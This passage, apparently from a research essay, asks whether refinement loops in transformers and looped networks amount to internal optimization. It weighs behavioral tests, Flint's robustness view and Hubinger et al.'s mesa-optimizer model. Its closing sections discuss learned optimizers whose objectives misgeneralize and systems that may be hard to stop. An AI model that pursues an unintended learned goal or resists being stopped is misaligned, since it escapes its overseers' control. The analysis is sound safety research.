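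Added rounds do almost nothing in the *attractor models* of *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026). In these models, an ordinary transformer first proposes an answer, and a smaller looped network then refines the answer until it reaches a fixed point. In language models with 140 to 770 million parameters, quality peaked after one round of refinement and was nearly as good with none. Parcae, by comparison, improved up to about eight rounds, the average number in its training.

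This doesn't rule out refinement in the attractor models. Without any refinement, the smallest one was already at least as good as a Parcae model of the same size after eight rounds. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found that the first transformer's proposals moved closer to the fixed point during training, until the loop had little left to do. Newton's rule for the square root of 2 would also seem useless if it always started at 1.41421356.

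The training method may therefore have moved the refinement out of the forward pass. The same paper reports that a model with 27 million parameters solved 91.4 percent of hard Sudoku puzzles, but Movahedi and colleagues reached 71.4 percent when they tried to reproduce the result.

Testing whether the loop can still improve a poor guess would require giving a trained attractor model a worse starting state and adding rounds. The loop receives the proposal both as its starting state and as an input in every round, so the experiment should change only the starting state. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad compared different starting states in smaller models with 60 million parameters. Perplexity was 43.87 when the loop started from zero and 34.05 when it started from the proposal. But they trained a separate model for each starting state, so the comparison doesn't show how either model would perform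 from the other's starting state.

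## How the tests combine, and what calling refinement optimization would imply

Testing an attractor model from a poor starting state would combine two of the four tests. The table applies all four tests to seven processes. "Slope only" means the process moves down some function but never compares scores. A function doesn't count if its definition has to include the answer.

| Process | Has an objective | Works from many starting guesses | Corrects a disturbed answer | Improves with more steps |
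|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column addition | no | no, ignores the guess | no | no |
| Series for e | no | no | no | yes |
| Loop that recomputes 478 + 256 | no | no, ignores the guess | yes | no, done after one round |
| Newton's rule | slope only | yes | yes | yes |
| Ball in a valley | slope only | yes | yes | yes |
| Looped network that settles | not shown | yes, for mazes | yes, for mazes | often, up to a point |
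| Ordinary transformer | only in small regression models | unclear, since the starting state is also the question | partly | mostly not, when layers repeat |

A process that improves its answer does not necessarily correct it, or vice versa. The series for e only improves its answer, while the recomputing loop corrects its answer but does not improve it any further.

Newton's rule has an objective only in a weak sense. It changes a positive guess x by (a/x − x)/2, which is the downhill slope of

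x²/4 − (a/2) · ln x

This function is lowest at √a, and anyone can write it down without knowing √a. But Newton's rule never computes the function, and people used the rule many centuries before anyone invented logarithms. If an objective has to be a score that the process compares, Newton's rule and the ball both fail one test and pass three.

The entries for the looped network come from different models. Maze networks recovered from a swapped state, while the evidence of better answers comes mostly from language models and Sudoku solvers. None of these studies ran all four tests on one network. This matters because a loop can recover without ever having the right answer. Even a loop with random weights can settle, and if it settles into the same state from every starting point, it will recover from any disturbance.

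### What a combination of tests would exclude

If a process must both correct disturbances and get closer to the correct answer, the series, the recomputing loop and the random network all drop out. But a small change to the recomputing loop gets it past both requirements. Suppose it still adds 478 and 256 in every round but moves the register only halfway to the sum:

s ← (s + 478 + 256)/2

From 0, the register goes to 367, 550.5 and 642.25. If someone then overwrites it with 1,000, it goes to 867, 800.5 and 767.25. This loop uses its current guess, works from every start, recovers from disturbances and improves in every round. It also moves down the slope of (s − 478 − 256)²/4. It fails only because this objective practically contains the answer. In each round, the program computes 478 + 256 in full and then moves the register only halfway to the result.

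A network might do something similar. To find out, researchers could check whether the loop's input already contains the final answer. In an attractor model, for instance, the loop receives a nearly finished answer in every round, so if it recovered from a disturbance, it might only be returning to that answer.

The combination also excludes processes that almost everyone would call optimizers. Suppose a route planner measures four routes in turn, with lengths of 7, 4, 9 and 6, and remembers the shortest so far. If someone replaces the remembered route with the one of length 9 just before the last comparison, the planner returns the route of length 6, because it never rechecks the route of length 4. The program that found √2 by comparing numbers on a finer and finer grid has the same weakness. If someone overwrites its guess with 5 when the grid spacing is 0.01, it moves to 4.99, then 4.989,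 and never gets much below that. Both programs compare scores, so they fit Hubinger's definition better than Newton's rule does.

The conjugate gradient method also fails to recover from a disturbance, for much the same reason. Efficient methods save work by reusing earlier results, such as the best route so far, and a disturbance can make those results wrong. The combined tests are therefore better as evidence than as a definition. Passing them all would be strong evidence that a network refines its answer, but a network might fail one because it is an efficient optimizer.

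### Optimization as a matter of degree

One could instead treat optimization as a matter of degree, as Flint does in *The ground of optimization*. He takes the ball in the valley and adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone gets stuck, but a capable robot lifts it over. The ball with the robot therefore withstands more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. Flint imagines a range of systems between these two, and he suggests measuring how far and in how many dimensions one can disturb a system before it stops heading for its target.

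This turns a dispute about a word into something researchers can measure. They could report how large a push a network recovers from, in how many directions, and at which layers. Robustness also matters in its own right, because a system that recovers from large pushes may be hard to stop.

Flint's notion of *duality*, or how clearly one can separate an optimizer from what it acts on, helps interpret the results. A robot moving a vase can adjust if someone shifts the vase, but a small change to the robot may disable it. In a looped network with input injection, the running state resembles the vase, and the weights and input resemble the robot. A push to the residual stream of an ordinary transformer may disturb both the optimizer and what it acts on, so a failure to recover wouldn't show that the transformer can't correct errors.

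But robustness isn't a single scale. One network might recover from large pushes in ten directions and another from small pushes in a thousand, and the definition doesn't determine which optimizes more. A memory chip with triple redundancy could rank above the conjugate gradient method. That is acceptable for Flint's purposes, since he wants to understand systems that stay on course, but it is far from what most people mean by optimization.

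### Optimization as internal structure

Hubinger and colleagues have a good reason not to rely on behavior. They note that arguably everything, even a brick, has a *behavioral objective*, an objective its behavior appears to maximize. For a bottle cap, the objective could be 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. This objective fits the cap's behavior but doesn't help predict it. An objective that a system uses in a search is more informative because the system will apply it in situations that never came up in training.

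They also offer a simple model of when training would produce such a search. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training supplies P bits in total and has to prepare a network for N situations that have nothing in common. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching by itself costs f(x) of those bits. Each situation then benefits from

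(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and giving the network the ability to do 5 bits of search uses 100 of them. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without the search and 90 + 5 = 95 with it, so the network does better without the search. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without it and 9 + 5 = 14 with it. A search helps more when the task is more varied, because the network can use it in every situation. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. They also expected recurrence and memory to make a learned search more likely, and pressure to finish quickly to make it less likely. If they are right, a search is more likely to form in looped networks than in ordinary transformers.

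Their worry, though, is a system that pushes toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. So even on their account, finding a search would be indirect evidence of such a system.

### Optimization as a useful description

A description can be useful even if it doesn't match the mechanism. Physicists can predict how light bends when it enters water by assuming that it takes the fastest route, although light doesn't compare routes. Someone could defend calling refinement in networks optimization in the same way, and much of the work on energies for transformers seems closest to this position.

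*YuriiFormer*, for example, uses its two energies to design new transformer blocks. It borrows from methods that converge faster than plain gradient descent, such as Nesterov's, which carries over some of the movement from earlier steps. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) also treats each attention layer and each MLP as a single step down an energy, and reports that this improves text modeling. The single step distinguishes it from related work on *Hopfield networks*, which are models of memory that can repeat an update until they reach a stored pattern. The paper says it is unclear whether repeated steps would be guaranteed to converge for the MLPs.

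The claim that refinement is optimization risks becoming unfalsifiable. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* shows that an attention layer takes one gradient step on a certain energy if one of its weight matrices is a fixed multiple of the product of two others. Trained layers don't have to meet this condition, and the paper suggests that this freedom may lead to a better optimization path. But if weights that meet the condition support the claim, and weights that don't are taken as a better path, no measurement of the weights could count against it.

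Adding objectives has a similar effect. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) studies transformers with linear attention and allows some weights to be nonzero, which complicates the usual derivation. It shows that the forward pass can still be written as preconditioned gradient descent, but on two groups of objectives. The proof may well be correct, but the more objectives a description allows, the less we can learn from it about what the network will do.

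The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* says that a useful description of a language model as doing gradient descent in its forward pass should specify which loss the model minimizes, how its activations represent that loss, how it derives the loss from a prompt, and which prompts trigger the process. The post examines two papers, including the one by von Oswald and colleagues, and finds neither convincing.

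I think most of these questions have decent answers for the small regression networks. The description even predicted how the trained layer would get worse on larger inputs. Nobody has given comparable answers for an ordinary language model.

### Whether a harmless objective matters

The comments on another forum post summarizing the same study, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, show that whether the word "optimization" applies to a network and whether the network is dangerous can be very different questions. The commenter davidad called the study "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". A second commenter agreed that the networks run an optimization process but thought this missed most of what makes optimizers worrying. This commenter wrote that a network that internally minimizes (x² − 2)² isn't important, that the danger comes from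 objectives that score outputs by their consequences in the real world, and that most functions are perfectly safe to optimize.

The reply was that the networks in the study fit the published definition of a mesa-optimizer, which doesn't mention power. If only systems that seek power counted as optimizers, gradient descent wouldn't be one. The second commenter accepted that such systems are optimizers and repeated that most worries concern a narrower class.

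So both sides can be right. One was arguing about which systems the word covers, and the other about which of those systems are dangerous. According to another comment, which I think is fair, the study weakens the claim that networks can't realistically learn an optimization algorithm, but not the claim that training favors objectives about making good predictions over objectives about affecting the world.

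Nostalgebraist argued that calling the regression networks optimizers is vacuous unless they can switch to a different objective. In his view, a program that can take the slope of any function differs from one that computes a single function that happens to be the slope of something, and the regression networks are the second kind.

The earlier example with the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) shows how hard switching would be. At w = 0, the slope of the loss is −7.5. If the loss were instead the average absolute error, the slope would be −1.5, because only the sign of each error would matter, not its size. A linear attention layer only multiplies and adds, so no choice of weights would make it compute this slope for all examples.

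The post's author thought it reasonable to require a search that can change its target, but wasn't sure how to apply the requirement. It's unclear, for instance, whether a prompt or a single parameter that switches a network between three kinds of error would be enough, or how much of a circuit can change before it is a new circuit. The requirement also seems too strict, since Flint's ball would fail it. Calling refinement optimization isn't vacuous without the requirement, because we don't have to invent the squared error after seeing what the network does. Still, the requirement picks out a case that matters for safety, because a network that stores its objective separately from the machinery that optimizes for it can have the wrong objective even when the machinery works perfectly.

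### What would follow for safety

Calling refinement optimization would mainly imply that a trained model could pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an optimizer's abilities might carry over to new situations while its objective does not, which differs from the ordinary mistakes all software makes on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network trained on the mazes in which a green arrow always marked the exit would get lost in a new maze if it had only learned a list of turns. If it had learned to search for arrows, it would find one efficiently, even if someone had moved the arrow away from the exit.

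If a model does optimize, choosing the right loss function for training isn't enough. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that such a model might take extreme actions that nobody intended. They are especially concerned about objectives and search procedures that "generalize to the real world".

The denoising layer of Smart and colleagues is a small example of such a mismatch. Minimizing its energy would lose some of the accuracy that training rewarded, but would do no worse harm than that.

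The mismatch is harmless because the energy concerns only an internal number. To see what is missing, suppose a program estimates the temperature of a room from two thermometers that read 19 and 21 degrees. It chooses the estimate s that minimizes

(s − 19)² + (s − 21)²

The lowest value is 2, at s = 20. If someone moved both thermometers to the same spot and they then agreed, the lowest value would be 0. Changing the room in this way would reduce the program's error further, but the program will never find that reduction because it varies only s, and both readings stay fixed while it runs.

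A goal about the room would require a different calculation:

- *Internal objective:* change the state s to lower E(s, input).
- *Objective about the world:* choose the action a whose predicted result has the best score.

The second calculation needs a set of possible actions, a way to predict their effects and a score for the predicted effects. A language model could refine its probabilities for the next word without any of these. The word it produces may affect what a reader does, but the refinement needn't depend on that effect.

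Objectives over internal states may still be harmful, because internal states can represent the world. The numbers inside the Sokoban network stand for moves, so its objective concerns boxes and targets, though only in a game. The research group Dovetail also holds that only some optimization is dangerous. It considers *agents* especially dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are trying to bring about changes. Its page *Defining optimization* attributes the danger of powerful AI to its ability to strongly optimize the environment.

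A lack of refinement wouldn't show that a model is safe. A language model can write down several plans, compare them and recommend the best one. This is a search over actions across many forward passes, each of which could be staged processing with no provisional answer to improve.

### Optimizing a part of the problem

A comment in the 2020 discussion of *The ground of optimization* gives a related reason for caution. A program may solve a subproblem by optimization even though its overall procedure doesn't iterate. For example, the quadratic formula gives x = 1 + √2 as one solution of x² − 2x − 1 = 0, and a program can find √2 with Newton's rule and then add 1. The program recovers if someone changes its guess for √2 while the rule is running, but if someone changes the final result to 5, it stays at 5. The objective that Newton's rule descends is also the wrong one for the whole problem,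 because its minimum is at about 1.414 and the solution is about 2.414.

The comment suggests that much reasoning works by splitting a large problem into small ones and solving those step by step. If an AI system does the same, the whole system may not do what people want even if each small optimizer has the right objective. For instance, an attention layer in a language model could use gradient descent to estimate a trend from the numbers in a prompt, and later layers could apply a fixed sequence of operations to the estimate without optimizing anything.

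The tests therefore apply to one quantity at a time. Evidence that a network refines its probabilities for the next word is almost no help in determining whether it also has a plan for the rest of the conversation.
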